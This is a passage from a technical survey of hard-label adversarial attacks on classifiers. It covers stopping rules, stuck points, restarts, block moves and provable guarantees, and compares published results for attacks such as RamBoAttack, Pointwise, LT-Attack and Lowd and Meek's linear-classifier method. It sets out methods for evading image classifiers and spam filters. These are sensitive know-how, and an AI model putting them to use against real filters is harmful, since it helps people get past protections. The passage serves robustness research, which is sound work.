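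Foolbox's version of the Boundary Attack, a random search by Brendel and colleagues, stops when the step size toward the original image falls below 0.0000001 or after 25,000 steps. The step size starts at 0.01, and the attack adjusts it by multiplying or dividing by 1.5, so reaching the tolerance takes at least 29 reductions. The first implementation also ran an additional check to confirm convergence, but Foolbox's current version leaves it out. Without such a check, a run of unlucky random directions could shrink the step size and end the search too early.

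### BlockDescent's moving average

Another option is to stop when the distance has hardly fallen over the last T queries. For BlockDescent, Vo and colleagues measure progress as

> Δ = (1/T) Σ (D_l − D_{l+T}), summed from l = q − 2T to l = q − T,

where q is the number of queries so far and D_l is the distance of the current image from x at query l. In effect, Δ is the average distance over the older T queries minus the average over the latest T. BlockDescent stops when Δ falls below a threshold.

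On CIFAR-10, T is 500 and the threshold is 0.01, so at a steady rate of progress BlockDescent stops when the distance falls by less than 0.00002 per query. On ImageNet, T is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.1. These thresholds are about 4% and 3%, respectively, of the median distances that the full attack, RamBoAttack, reached after 50,000 queries.

The average is necessary because a coordinate search makes progress in jumps. Most queries change nothing, and then one accepted block lowers the distance noticeably. Suppose the search accepts one move every 600 queries, and each move lowers the distance by 0.05. If a simple test measured the drop over successive windows of 500 queries, one window in six would contain no accepted move, and the test would stop the search while it was still making steady progress. The moving average stays between 0.04 and 0.05, well above the threshold.

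The disadvantage is that Δ lags behind changes in distance. A drop in distance has almost no effect on Δ at first, has its full effect 500 queries later, and has no effect after 1,000. If progress in this example suddenly stops, the moving average takes about 900 queries to fall below 0.01.

A low Δ doesn't show that BlockDescent is at a stuck point. On CIFAR-10, BlockDescent moves one block at a time, so a cycle has 3,072 candidates, but the test covers only the last 1,000 queries. On a 224 × 224 photograph, where it moves 16 blocks at a time, a cycle has 9,408 candidates and the test covers the last 2,000 queries. Blocks the search hasn't reached yet could still succeed. The test can also stop the search because the step is too large, even though smaller steps in the next cycle would have worked.

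### The simpler test for gradient-estimating attacks

RamBoAttack runs a gradient-estimating attack before BlockDescent and another after it. For these two stages, Vo and colleagues use a simpler test:

1. Record the current distance from x.
2. Run the attack until it has used more than T queries.
3. Measure how much the distance has fallen. If the drop is below the threshold, stop. Otherwise, start again from step 1.

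The attack counts queries over several iterations because the number per iteration varies. On CIFAR-10, T is 500 for HopSkipJump and 400 for Sign-OPT, another attack that estimates gradients from hard labels. The threshold is 0.01 for both. On ImageNet, T is 2,000 for HopSkipJump and 1,000 for Sign-OPT, and the threshold is 1 for both, ten times the threshold for BlockDescent.

A single slow window is enough to trigger this test. In the first two stages, a false alarm from either test does little harm, because RamBoAttack moves on to its next stage. The test ends the attack only in the third stage. Someone who runs BlockDescent on its own should use a longer window or a confirming pass, because the test would then end the attack instead of switching methods.

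Even when a search has truly stalled, it can be far from the minimum. Vo and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 example in which the attack must make the network label an image of a car as a dog. The gradient-estimating attacks stalled and made no further progress even with 100,000 queries. On most such hard cases, RamBoAttack found smaller perturbations than these attacks did, so another method may still make progress after one stalls.

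### CoordinateGreedy's ratio of logarithms

CoordinateGreedy, the method of Li and colleagues that starts from the original input and minimises an objective Q, should stop when Q has almost stopped changing. The printed algorithm instead stops when

> ln Q(zₖ) / ln Q(zₖ₋₁) ≤ ε,

where zₖ is the input after k updates. If progress stalls, the two values of Q are equal and the ratio is 1. With a small ε, the loop therefore continues forever in exactly the situation where it should stop. The table shows what the test does with ε = 0.01.

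| Q before | Q after | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Continues without progress |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0.987 | Continues |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.006 | Stops after a large improvement |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.26 | Stops after a large improvement |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.32 | Continues |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | Undefined | Fails |

The last case can occur because Q includes the classifier's score, which is negative for inputs that evade the filter.

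A larger ε doesn't fix the test. With ε = 0.99, the loop would stop when Q fell from 5 to 4.9 but continue when Q stayed at 5. With ε = 1, it would stop after the first update that left Q unchanged.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, present CoordinateGreedy again for features that are either 0 or 1. They print the algorithm twice without correcting the ratio either time. The experiments in both papers probably used a different stopping test, since a loop that never stopped would have produced no results.

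Reversing the inequality would help only when Q stays above 1. Comparing the absolute change in Q with ε works for any value of Q, but doing so after every update would still stop the search too early. CoordinateGreedy draws features at random, and updating a feature that already has its best value leaves Q unchanged. If only three of 30 features can still improve Q, the next update has a 90% chance of leaving Q unchanged.

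The stopping rule should therefore compare Q before and after a full shuffled pass, which tries each feature once. For 30 binary features, the number in one of Li and colleagues' spam experiments, a pass takes 30 draws, while drawing with replacement would take about 120 on average to try them all. If no flip lowers Q during the pass, the result is a local minimum of Q with respect to single flips.

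### Query budgets

A query budget limits the number of queries an attack can make and lets researchers compare attacks under equal conditions. Stopping when the budget runs out guarantees nothing about the final point, which may be 1-minimal or still contain many unnecessary changes.

The size of the budget can even decide which attack looks best. In targeted CIFAR-10 tests, Zhou and colleagues measured the median share of channel values that remained changed:

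| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| SparseEvo | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| RLGPA | 8.7% | 0.85% |

SparseEvo had the smallest perturbations at 1,000 queries, and RLGPA had the smallest at 2,000. Pointwise's median had just fallen by almost half when the query budget ran out, so 22.4% is weak evidence of where it would have stopped by itself.

In the untargeted tests, by contrast, Pointwise's median was 0.59% after both 200 and 500 queries. The share of images with at most 5% of their values changed still rose from 91% to 96%, so the extra queries did help on some images.

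RLGPA has no convergence test. Its loop ends when the budget runs out or no changes remain, but the second condition can't occur because an image with no changes is the original, which doesn't pass the adversarial test. The method counts consecutive decisions without gain, but uses this count only to choose its next action.

### Target distances and lower bounds

A search can stop once it reaches a target distance, such as an L2 distance of 0.5. This is enough if the only question is whether the classifier fails within that distance. But the result shouldn't go into an average of minimum distances. If the search stops just below 0.5 on most images, the average will be close to 0.5 whether the true minimum is 0.4 or 0.1.

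Users can also enter the target distance in the wrong units. According to a copy of Foolbox's changelog on PyUp, attacks have accepted an optional distance threshold since version 2.0.0. An older Foolbox documentation page, *Decision-based attacks*, lists mean squared change as the Pointwise attack's default distance measure. For a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 0.5 is a mean squared change of about 0.0003. A user who wanted that L2 size but entered 0.5 as the threshold would accept any perturbation with an L2 size up to 19.8.

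The strongest rule compares the current distance with a proven lower bound on the minimum. If the search has found an adversarial example at distance 0.50 and it is proven that none exist below 0.48, more searching can reduce the distance by at most 0.02. The simplest case is an adversarial example with one changed pixel, which has the smallest possible L0 size because the original image isn't adversarial.

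This rule seldom stops the search on large networks, where provable bounds tend to be far below the distances that attacks reach. It can stop the search wrongly if the bound applies to a different norm, a different set of permitted inputs or an earlier version of the classifier. A bound for untargeted examples is also valid for targeted ones, but the gap between the bound and the attack's distance may then never close.

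### Hidden rules in a Pointwise implementation

The Pointwise code from MindSpore appears to stop when no reset succeeds, but it also contains two other rules.

One stopping rule limits the reset phase to 1,000 rounds. Each round ends after its first successful reset, so this phase can remove at most 1,000 changes. The bisection phase that follows also has a limit of 1,000 rounds and changes only one value per round, so the whole attack can reset at most 2,000 values.

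On MNIST, the limit never affects resets, because an image has only 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10, an image from another class may differ from the original in all 3,072 channel values. The attack would then leave at least 1,072 of them changed, even if 20 changes were enough. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it would leave at least 148,528 of the 150,528 values changed. Users can raise the limit with the `max_iter` setting, which defaults to 1,000.

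The other rule is a distance threshold. After each round, the code divides the squared L2 distance by the square root of the number of input values and ends the phase if the result is at most 0.01. This threshold is an L2 distance of about 0.53 on MNIST and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. The 0.01 is hard-coded, so it can't be changed through the attack's settings.

Salt-and-pepper noise rarely triggers this threshold early, because its changes are large. A starting example from another attack can trigger it at once, even if it changes many pixels, because the threshold is on L2 and the search is supposed to minimise L0. For example, if the starting example changes 100 MNIST pixels by 0.05 each, its L2 size is only 0.5. The reset and bisection phases each stop after one round, so at least 98 changes remain even if most of them are unnecessary.

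The bisection phase has the opposite problem, because it counts any change in a pixel's value as progress. A pixel that differs by 0.5 may move by as little as 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level, and this is enough to start another round of the search. The code may use many queries on improvements that disappear when the image is saved.

The user can't tell from the output which rule ended the attack, because the code returns only the image, the number of queries and a success flag. It sets the flag to true after every search without testing the final image, so the flag can be true even when the flaw in the bisection phase, described earlier, has left the image no longer adversarial.

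Foolbox's current Pointwise attack has only two settings, one for the starting attack and one that switches bisection on or off, so users can't set a limit on rounds or a distance threshold. The older version had an optional threshold, which was off by default. The loop may still contain a built-in limit, like MindSpore's fixed threshold, so users should read the code of the version they run. The first releases of Foolbox 3 lacked the attack, and the release notes list it as an addition in version 3.3.2 (bethgelab, 2022).

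Brendel (2019), in *BrendelBethge attacks*, published code for a gradient-based attack that logs "Progress is too slow. Finishing optimization" when the distance has changed by less than 0.1% over recent iterations. Despite this message, the attack continues, and halves its step with a probability of one in ten. It stops when the step falls below 0.000001, which takes 20 halvings from the default step of 1, or about 200 stalled checks on average. The default limit of 100 iterations will usually end the run first.

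### A practical combination

No single rule is enough for most searches. A test for slow progress saves queries, a budget limits the cost, and a final pass of single resets shows whether the result is 1-minimal. For L0, they fit together as follows:

1. Set a total query budget that includes finding the starting example, and put aside a few queries for checking the saved file.
2. Run the main search with any order and group size. End it when the last T queries have brought no progress, or when the remaining budget is only twice the number of changed coordinates.
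3. Try to reset each changed coordinate on its own, in shuffled order. Keep every reset that works.
4. Continue until every remaining coordinate has failed since the last success, or until the budget is spent.

The main search can use a short T because the confirming pass will find any single resets the search missed. The factor of two in step 2 allows for a second pass if any reset in the first one succeeds. For L1 or L2, the reserve must also cover bisection and another pass after it. The search can stop at any point if it reaches a target distance or if its current distance matches a lower bound.

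Here is a possible log for one image with a budget of 2,000 queries, leaving out the check of the saved file:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule that ended the main search | Reserve reached at query 1,850, with 75 changes left |
| Rule that ended the run | Every remaining reset failed |
| Queries used | 1,968 |
| Last improvement | Query 1,897 |
| Confirming pass | 4 resets accepted, then 71 of 71 failed |

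This result is 1-minimal, although the main search alone would have left four unnecessary changes. If the run had ended at query 2,000 with the last improvement at query 1,995, a larger budget would probably have given a smaller perturbation. If the last improvement had come at query 600, a shorter T could have saved most of the queries that followed.

For a whole test set, the log should also record how many runs each stopping rule ended. If 40 of 100 runs ended because they used up the query budget, the distances for those images are probably larger than the same search would have reached with more queries. Averaging them with the other 60 would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

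## Where the search gets stuck, and what restarts and larger moves do about it

The search may still be far from the minimum after a full pass in which every move failed. How far depends on the shape of the decision boundary, the norm and the starting example.

### A slanted boundary

In the earlier example, x = (0, 0) and z is adversarial when z₁ + z₂ is at least 1. Every point on the line z₁ + z₂ = 1 with no negative coordinate is a stuck point. At (0.9, 0.1), for example, moving either coordinate toward zero brings the sum below 1, so the point is no longer adversarial. The L2 sizes of these stuck points range from 0.71 at (0.5, 0.5) to 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the runs from (3, 3) described earlier ended at both extremes.

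The gap between the worst stuck point and the smallest perturbation grows with the number of coordinates. If d changes must sum to at least 1, the smallest perturbation in L2 changes each coordinate by 1/d. Its L2 size is √(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d, and its L-infinity size is 1/d. The worst stuck point puts the whole change into one coordinate and has size 1 in both norms.

| Number of coordinates | Worst stuck point, either norm | Minimum in L2 | Minimum in L-infinity |
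|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 1 | 0.036 | 0.0013 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

Full resets lead to the worst stuck point. If every coordinate starts with a change of 1, each reset succeeds until only one change is left. That result has the smallest possible L0 size, but its L2 size on MNIST would be 28 times the minimum. Real networks don't give every pixel the same weight, so the table shows how bad a stuck point can be rather than what is typical.

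### Unequal weights and L1

All the stuck points on the line z₁ + z₂ = 1 have an L1 size of 1, so under L1 it doesn't matter which one the search reaches, but this is true only because the two weights are equal. Suppose instead that z is adversarial when z₁ + 10z₂ is at least 10, and the search starts from (10, 1), where z₁ + 10z₂ is 20.

Resetting the first coordinate leaves (0, 1), with a total change of 1, while resetting the second leaves (10, 0), with a total change of 10. Both points have a weighted sum of 10, so neither can shrink further, and the order of the resets alone makes one result ten times as large as the other. For any weighted sum like this, the worst stuck point is larger than the L1 minimum by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

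Trying the smallest change first gives the wrong answer here. Ordering the changes by their size times their gradient doesn't help either, because both products equal 10. For L1, a search with gradient access should first try the coordinates with the smallest gradients, since they contribute least to the error per unit of change.

### Narrow regions, separate regions and range limits

A search can also stop early because the adversarial region is narrow. Suppose z is adversarial when its two coordinates are exactly equal and sum to at least 0.4. From (0.8, 0.8), changing either coordinate alone breaks the equality, so the search stays at an L2 size of 1.13, although (0.2, 0.2) is also adversarial and has a size of 0.28. If the coordinates may differ by up to 0.1, single-coordinate moves can zigzag down to (0.2, 0.2), but this takes seven successful moves, each with its own bisection.

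The search may also start in an adversarial region that is separate from the one nearest to x. An untargeted attack on a ten-class network, for example, can end in any of nine wrong classes. Moves toward x keep each coordinate between its starting value and its value in x, so if the starting example brightens a pixel that the nearest adversarial example darkens, no order of such moves will reach that nearest example. The starting example fixes one of up to 2ᵈ combinations of brighter and darker, where d is the number of changed coordinates.

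A method that moves away from x can get stuck when a coordinate is at the edge of its permitted range. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes this for a gradient attack that raises the classifier's loss within a fixed L1 size. The steepest L1 step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. If that pixel is already fully white and the gradient points towards brighter values, clipping undoes the step. The gradient is then unchanged, so the attack picks the same pixel again.

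Maini and colleagues avoid the loop by choosing only among pixels that can still move in the desired direction. They also spread each step over a random number of pixels, between 5 and 20, because changing one pixel at a time is slow. A search that only moves toward x can't leave the permitted range, but if it uses the exchanges described next, it must also choose only among pixels that can still move in the desired direction.

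### Exchanging change between two coordinates

On the slanted boundary, the search can move from (1, 0) to the minimum at (0.5, 0.5) by lowering the first coordinate by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 in one move. It would reject either change alone, because lowering the first coordinate gives (0.5, 0), which isn't adversarial, and raising the second gives (1, 0.5), which is farther from x.

More generally, moving an amount t from a coordinate with change a to one with change b alters the squared L2 distance by

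> −2t(a − b − t),

which is a decrease as long as t is smaller than a − b. In four dimensions, three exchanges are enough to go from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), halving the L2 size.

When the weights differ, lowering coordinate i by a small amount s requires raising coordinate j by swᵢ/wⱼ. This exchange reduces the L2 distance if zᵢ/wᵢ is greater than zⱼ/wⱼ. Once all these ratios are equal, no exchange helps, and the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. So on a flat boundary, small exchanges get stuck only at the L2 minimum, provided no coordinate reaches the edge of its range.

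For L-infinity, the search has to accept exchanges that leave the norm unchanged but lower L2, just as it has to accept single moves that leave the norm unchanged but lower L1. For example, an exchange from (0.5, 0.5, 0) may leave L-infinity at 0.5 but lower L2.

With hard labels the weights are unknown, but a single query can rule out an exchange. If the search lowers one change from a to a − s, the other can rise from b to at most

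> √(b² + a² − (a − s)²)

before the L2 distance stops falling. The search tests a value just below this limit. If the image isn't adversarial there, smaller rises won't work either, unless a larger change can undo the error. If it is adversarial, bisection finds the smallest rise that works.

The main drawback is the number of pairs. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs. If only 20 pixels remain changed, pairing each with every unchanged pixel gives 15,280 candidates, still about twenty times as many queries as a pass of single moves over the whole image. Exchanges with unchanged pixels also raise L0 unless they reset the first pixel completely. For L0, the useful exchange restores one change so that two others can be reset.

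### Moving blocks and changing tree leaves

Moving a block of several coordinates toward x at once solves the narrow-region problem. From (0.8, 0.8), lowering both coordinates together reaches (0.2, 0.2) directly. Block moves don't help on the slanted boundary, because every coordinate there adds to the error and moving any block toward x brings the sum below 1. They help when changes to different coordinates cancel each other or work only in combination.

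Decision-tree ensembles show how much larger moves can gain. Each tree asks whether single features are above or below certain thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which has a fixed score, and the ensemble adds up the scores. The output is therefore constant within boxes and jumps at their edges. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, compare three ways of moving from one box to another:

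- **One feature:** move a single feature just past the edge of the current box.
- **LT-Attack:** change the leaf that one tree reaches while all the other trees keep theirs. This may move several features.
- **Any leaf:** move to the nearest point in any other leaf of any tree, even if other trees then change leaves too.

Moving one feature at a time often gets stuck because several features together define a leaf, so no single feature may be enough to reach it. These are the average L2 sizes and times per example for 500 test examples on each dataset:

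| Dataset | One feature | LT-Attack | Any leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.229 (0.07 s) | 0.108 (0.11 s) | 0.081 (2.37 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.181 (0.06 s) | 0.096 (0.22 s) | 0.080 (3.93 s) |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.011 (0.02 s) | 0.009 (0.03 s) | 0.008 (3.17 s) |

On MNIST, LT-Attack halved the perturbation and took about 50% more time. Trying any leaf reduced it by another quarter but took more than 20 times as long as LT-Attack. LT-Attack is fast because it checks only trees whose current leaf has an edge at the current point. Zhang and colleagues prove that changing the leaf of any other tree can't bring the point closer to x.

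LT-Attack needs full access to the trees. Hard-label queries don't show which features share a leaf, so the blocks in a hard-label search have to be guesses. For images, square patches like BlockDescent's are a reasonable guess.

### Rotating the axes

Rotating the coordinates turns an exchange into a single-coordinate move. For the slanted boundary, let u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The test then depends only on u and passes when u is at least 0.71. The stuck point (1, 0) has u = v = 0.71, and setting v to 0 moves it to (0.5, 0.5) in one query.

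Rotating the axes works only if one of the new axes points at the boundary. A random rotation in 784 dimensions almost never produces such an axis, so the boundary stays slanted relative to nearly all the new axes and the search gets stuck much as before. Rotation also preserves only L2, because resetting v changes two pixels at once and can raise L0.

Some evolutionary methods learn suitable axes during the search. CMA-ES draws random candidates from a normal distribution and adjusts the distribution to fit the best ones. Its covariance matrix records which coordinates should change together, so the method can learn directions that combine several coordinates. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, explain why the full matrix is impractical for large images. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the matrix would have about 22.7 billion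 entries and take up some 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

Their attack, DACES, keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. This saves memory, but the method then treats the coordinates as independent and no longer learns rotations. One version instead searches a coarse 16 × 16 grid for each colour and enlarges the result to the full image, so each search coordinate changes a block of 14 × 14 pixels.

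### Alternating with estimated gradients

A gradient-based method can leave the stuck points on the slanted boundary because the gradient at (1, 0) gives both coordinates equal weight. With hard labels, the attack has to estimate the gradient's direction by testing many random perturbations. According to Zhang and colleagues, Sign-OPT uses 200 queries per iteration and HopSkipJump uses between 100 and 632. Each estimate covers all the coordinates at once, while exchanges would have to go through them in pairs.

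Gradient estimates have weaknesses of their own. They become noisy where the boundary is nearly flat, and following them can lead into the nearest dip instead of the deepest one. Vo and colleagues built a two-dimensional toy to show this. A point is adversarial if it lies above the curve

> z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³,

and the original input lies below it. The curve has one dip about 2.0 deep near z₁ = 0.1 and another about 2.9 deep near z₁ = 1.7. Between them it rises to zero at z₁ = 1, so a search that follows the boundary from one dip to the other must first climb.

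A large step along one coordinate can avoid the climb because the search tests only the point where the step ends. For example, a step from (0.1, −2) to (1.7, −2) goes from one dip to the other, although most of the points between them aren't adversarial. If the original input is on the right-hand side, this step also reduces the distance to it.

Vo and colleagues designed a curve, chose a starting point, and ran each attack from it 100,000 times. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the optimum, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. RamBoAttack, which uses BlockDescent between two stages of gradient estimation, always ended at or near it. Vo and colleagues note that all the rival methods can find the optimum from other starting points. The experiment therefore shows that such traps can exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

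Vo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment gives more evidence about real networks. It used 90,000 pairs of an original image and a target class, with 50,000 queries per pair. They called a pair hard for an attack if the final L2 distance stayed above a chosen threshold. RamBoAttack left about half as many hard pairs as HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT did at a threshold of 0.7, a fifth as many at 0.8, and a tenth as many at thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1.

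Results on smaller, balanced sets show where the improvement comes from. The CIFAR-10 set has 900 pairs and the ImageNet set has 1,000, again with 50,000 queries per pair. The table gives L2 sizes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 median | ImageNet mean | ImageNet median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.460 | 0.273 | 7.09 | 4.87 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.420 | 0.267 | 7.79 | 5.87 |
| RamBoAttack, HopSkipJump first | 0.300 | 0.260 | 4.80 | 3.92 |
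| RamBoAttack, Sign-OPT only | 0.306 | 0.261 | 5.02 | 3.84 |

On CIFAR-10 the medians are almost equal, but the means differ by about 30%. Most pairs gained little from BlockDescent, while a minority gained a lot. The last row is the fairest test of BlockDescent, because both of its gradient stages use the same method as the Sign-OPT row. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack did about as well as competing attacks, probably because reaching any wrong class is easier than reaching a particular one.

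Comparing attacks on pairs where the older ones had failed could have exaggerated RamBoAttack's advantage. Vo and colleagues therefore also collected 115 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack, and it still found smaller perturbations on them than the other attacks did. But they say that no method can guarantee finding the global minimum on this kind of problem.

### How much the starting example matters

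The same search can give very different results from different starting examples. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) attacked one MNIST image from about 400 random starting points. Sign-OPT ended at L2 sizes between 1.36 and 1.55 against a neural network, and between 0.5 and 1.5 against boosted decision trees. The trees could therefore look three times as robust from one start as from another.

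Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack was less sensitive to its starting point, and its runs on the neural network mostly ended with perturbations between 1.41 and 1.47. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the attack being able to move on both sides of the boundary. The best Sign-OPT run found a perturbation below that range, so a method can give consistent results without being close to the minimum.

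Pigmans (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how the number of random starts affects LT-Attack on nine datasets. The average distance kept falling as the number rose from 2 to 100, or to 50 on the three largest datasets. The exception was a small breast cancer dataset with ten features and four trees, where the attack reached the exact minimum.

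Pigmans then ran 1,000 starts on each of about 100 inputs per dataset and compared the results with the exact minimum in L-infinity. On the breast cancer data, even the hardest inputs needed fewer than 50 starts on average to reach the minimum. On MNIST, with 784 features and 400 trees, for most inputs none of the 1,000 starts reached it. But every dataset had inputs where almost any start worked, so giving all inputs the same number of starts wastes time on the easy ones.

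Choosing the starts systematically did not help. For the two smallest datasets, Pigmans tried every combination of raising or lowering each feature, which gives 1,024 directions for ten features and 256 for eight. Compared with 50 random starts, the 1,024 directions did worse and the 256 did about as well, and the runs took 5 to 20 times as long. Random starts may do better because they leave some features close to their original values.

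When starts were drawn closer to the original, with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the attack failed to find any starting example for about 10% of the breast cancer inputs. These were mostly the inputs with large minimum distances, so leaving them out lowered the average distance by about 15%, which looked like an improvement.

Reusing starting points that had worked well on other inputs helped only sometimes. For each new input, Pigmans took the best starting point from every earlier input of the same class and used the five closest to the new input. With starting points from 100 other inputs available, this worked about as well as 50 random starts on the breast cancer data, but no better than five random starts on MNIST.

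Duwe and colleagues start their search at the original image instead. DACES draws random perturbations around it and widens the distribution until at least one causes an error. This saves the queries needed to shrink a very large perturbation, but a starting example with a small perturbation can still lie in the wrong region.

### What random restarts can guarantee

Li and colleagues give a general argument for restarts. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which the search reaches it. If the basin of the global minimum has positive volume, each random start has a fixed chance p > 0 of landing in it. The chance that n independent starts all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The same holds if there are finitely many possible inputs, because a random start might be the global minimum itself.

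The argument doesn't establish how many starts are enough. With 30 binary features, a random start has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being the minimum. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the chance of a suboptimal result fell quickly with more restarts, but Pigmans's results on MNIST show that this doesn't always happen.

If a success takes 50 starts on average, the chance p that a single start succeeds is 2%. Fifty starts then find the minimum with a probability of only 64%, and reaching 95% takes 149 starts. If 1,000 starts have all failed, p could still be as high as 0.3%, so the minimum might turn up after a few hundred more starts or practically never.

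The condition about volume can fail too. On the slanted boundary, suppose the search starts from a random adversarial point with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and bisects the first coordinate. It ends at (1 − z₂, z₂), which is the minimum only if z₂ is exactly 0.5, and the probability of that is zero. But about 19% of starts come close, ending with an L2 size below 0.72, and 20 starts include at least one of these with a probability of about 99%.

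In 784 dimensions, restarts of this kind are almost useless. If the changes start at random sizes between 0 and 1, full resets in random order continue until fewer than three changes remain on average. A perturbation with k changes that sum to 1 has an L2 size of at least 1/√k, or 0.58 for three changes, while the minimum is 0.036. The search needs different moves because restarting it changes which pixels remain but nearly always gives a similar size.

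Restarts are most useful when the outcome depends on luck early in the search. They can reuse the same starting example with a new order of resets, which saves the queries needed to find another. In the earlier example with five changes, 14 of the 120 orders ended with one change too many. The probability that two random orders both do so is 1.4%.

Stopping poor runs early reduces the computation that restarts need. Running all 32 starts for six rounds each takes 192 rounds in total. Dropping the worse half of the remaining starts after each round reduces the total to 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. However, this can discard a start that improves slowly at first but would have ended closest to x.

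BOSH, the method of Xiao and colleagues, combines this halving with new starts. It records every direction it has tried, separates the best 20% from the rest, and draws new directions from the areas where good results were common. The final best result usually came from one of these later starts. BOSH needed about a tenth as many queries as ordinary restarts to reach a similar solution quality.

### Running different attacks

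Since methods get stuck in different places, running several and keeping the smallest perturbation can do better than repeating one method. Duwe and colleagues compared five hard-label attacks on ImageNet networks, scoring each by its perturbation size summed over the whole run. CGBA had the best score on the VGG-16 and ViT networks but the worst on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, where DACES was best. On CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump had the best average score for three of the four networks.

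Keeping the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image gave an average L2 size of 1.44, compared with 2.26 without DACES. Adding any fifth run would account for some of that difference, because another attempt can only lower the minimum, and the comparison doesn't include a second run of one of the other four attacks. At 30,000 queries per attack, the five attacks use 150,000 queries per image.

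## What can and cannot be proved about the result

Restarts and larger moves can improve a result, but they don't show how good it is. People often say that a search has "converged", which can mean any of four things:

- The distances settle, meaning that the distance from the original input x approaches a limit.
- The search halts after a finite number of moves.
- The end point is stuck, so no allowed single-coordinate move can bring it closer to x. If the only moves are resets, this means that the support is 1-minimal.
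- The end point is the global minimum, so no adversarial example is closer to x.

We can easily prove that the distances converge and that a reset search halts. Proving that the end point is stuck requires a final check, and proving that it is the global minimum requires assumptions about the classifier.

### Settling and halting

Under the strict acceptance rule, the distance never rises and can't fall below zero, so it converges whatever the classifier does. If every move takes a coordinate toward its original value without passing it, each coordinate converges for the same reason, so the points converge too.

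The limit may not be adversarial. Suppose an input has one feature, x = 0, and z is adversarial when z > 1. A search that starts at 2 and halves the excess over 1 at each step visits 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. Its distance from x approaches 1, but z = 1 isn't adversarial, and the search never halts. There is no minimal perturbation, because every adversarial example has another one closer to x. This can't happen with 8-bit images, because there are only finitely many of them.

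A search by resets always halts. Every accepted reset lowers L0 by one, and L0 can't reach zero because x itself isn't adversarial, so a search that starts with s changed coordinates accepts at most s − 1 resets. It ends after a pass in which no reset is accepted. A search by partial moves on an 8-bit image also halts, because each accepted move lowers the L1 size by at least one grey level.

### What it takes to prove the other two

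As shown earlier, the result of a reset search is 1-minimal if every remaining reset has been tried from the final point and failed. If the test is monotone, a single pass is enough. Both guarantees assume that the classifier always returns the same output for the same input.

With continuous values, no finite number of hard-label queries can prove that a point is stuck. The search can test many values between a coordinate's current and original values, but an interval of adversarial values may still lie between two of them, however close together they are. If we know that the label changes only once along each coordinate, a failed step rules out every longer step in the same direction.

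A global minimum is much harder to prove. Lowd and Meek give the extreme case of a spam filter that lets through only two messages. The spammer knows one, but the other is closer to the original. Each blocked message rules out only itself, so the spammer can find the better one only by a lucky guess or by brute force. With 30 yes-or-no features, that could take about a billion queries. A faster computer wouldn't reduce this number, because the spammer can get the missing information only through queries.

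### Linear classifiers with continuous features

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ and compares the sum with a threshold. Lowd and Meek measure the change between x and z by a linear cost, Σ aᵢ|zᵢ − xᵢ|, where aᵢ is how much a one-unit change in feature i counts. When every aᵢ is 1, this is the L1 size. They prove that an attacker who sees only hard labels can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible value, for any ε above zero. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

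The attacker only has to change one feature. Each unit of weighted change in feature i moves the total by |wᵢ|/aᵢ, so the smallest weighted change that works is entirely in the feature with the highest ratio. In the earlier example with the test z₁ + 10z₂ ≥ 10, that feature is z₂, which needs a change of 1, while z₁ would need a change of 10.

The attacker doesn't know the weights, so the algorithm first measures them:

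1. Start from a blocked input and change its features one at a time to match an input that gets through. When the label changes, the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight. Call its weight 1 or −1, since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't affect the labels.
2. Use binary search on this feature to find an input that only just gets through, then move the feature one unit further away from the blocked side. The total is now about 1 away from the threshold.
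3. From there, move each other feature on its own until the label changes. A feature that has to move by 4 has a weight of about 1/4. If even a very large move has no effect, treat the weight as zero.
4. Pick the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and search along it from x for the boundary.

The search for the weights and the final search each add a relative error of at most ε/4. Together they multiply the cost by at most (1 + ε/4)², which is less than 1 + ε if ε is below 8.

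This guarantee doesn't hold for most coordinate searches because they never measure the weights. They only move toward x, and may end with the whole change in a feature with a small weight, where it takes a larger change to alter the label. The proof also assumes that a feature can change by any amount. A pixel has a limited range, so the attacker may have to push the best pixel to its limit, then the second best, and so on until the label changes. This procedure is still optimal for a linear classifier.

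### Why resets alone can be far from the minimum

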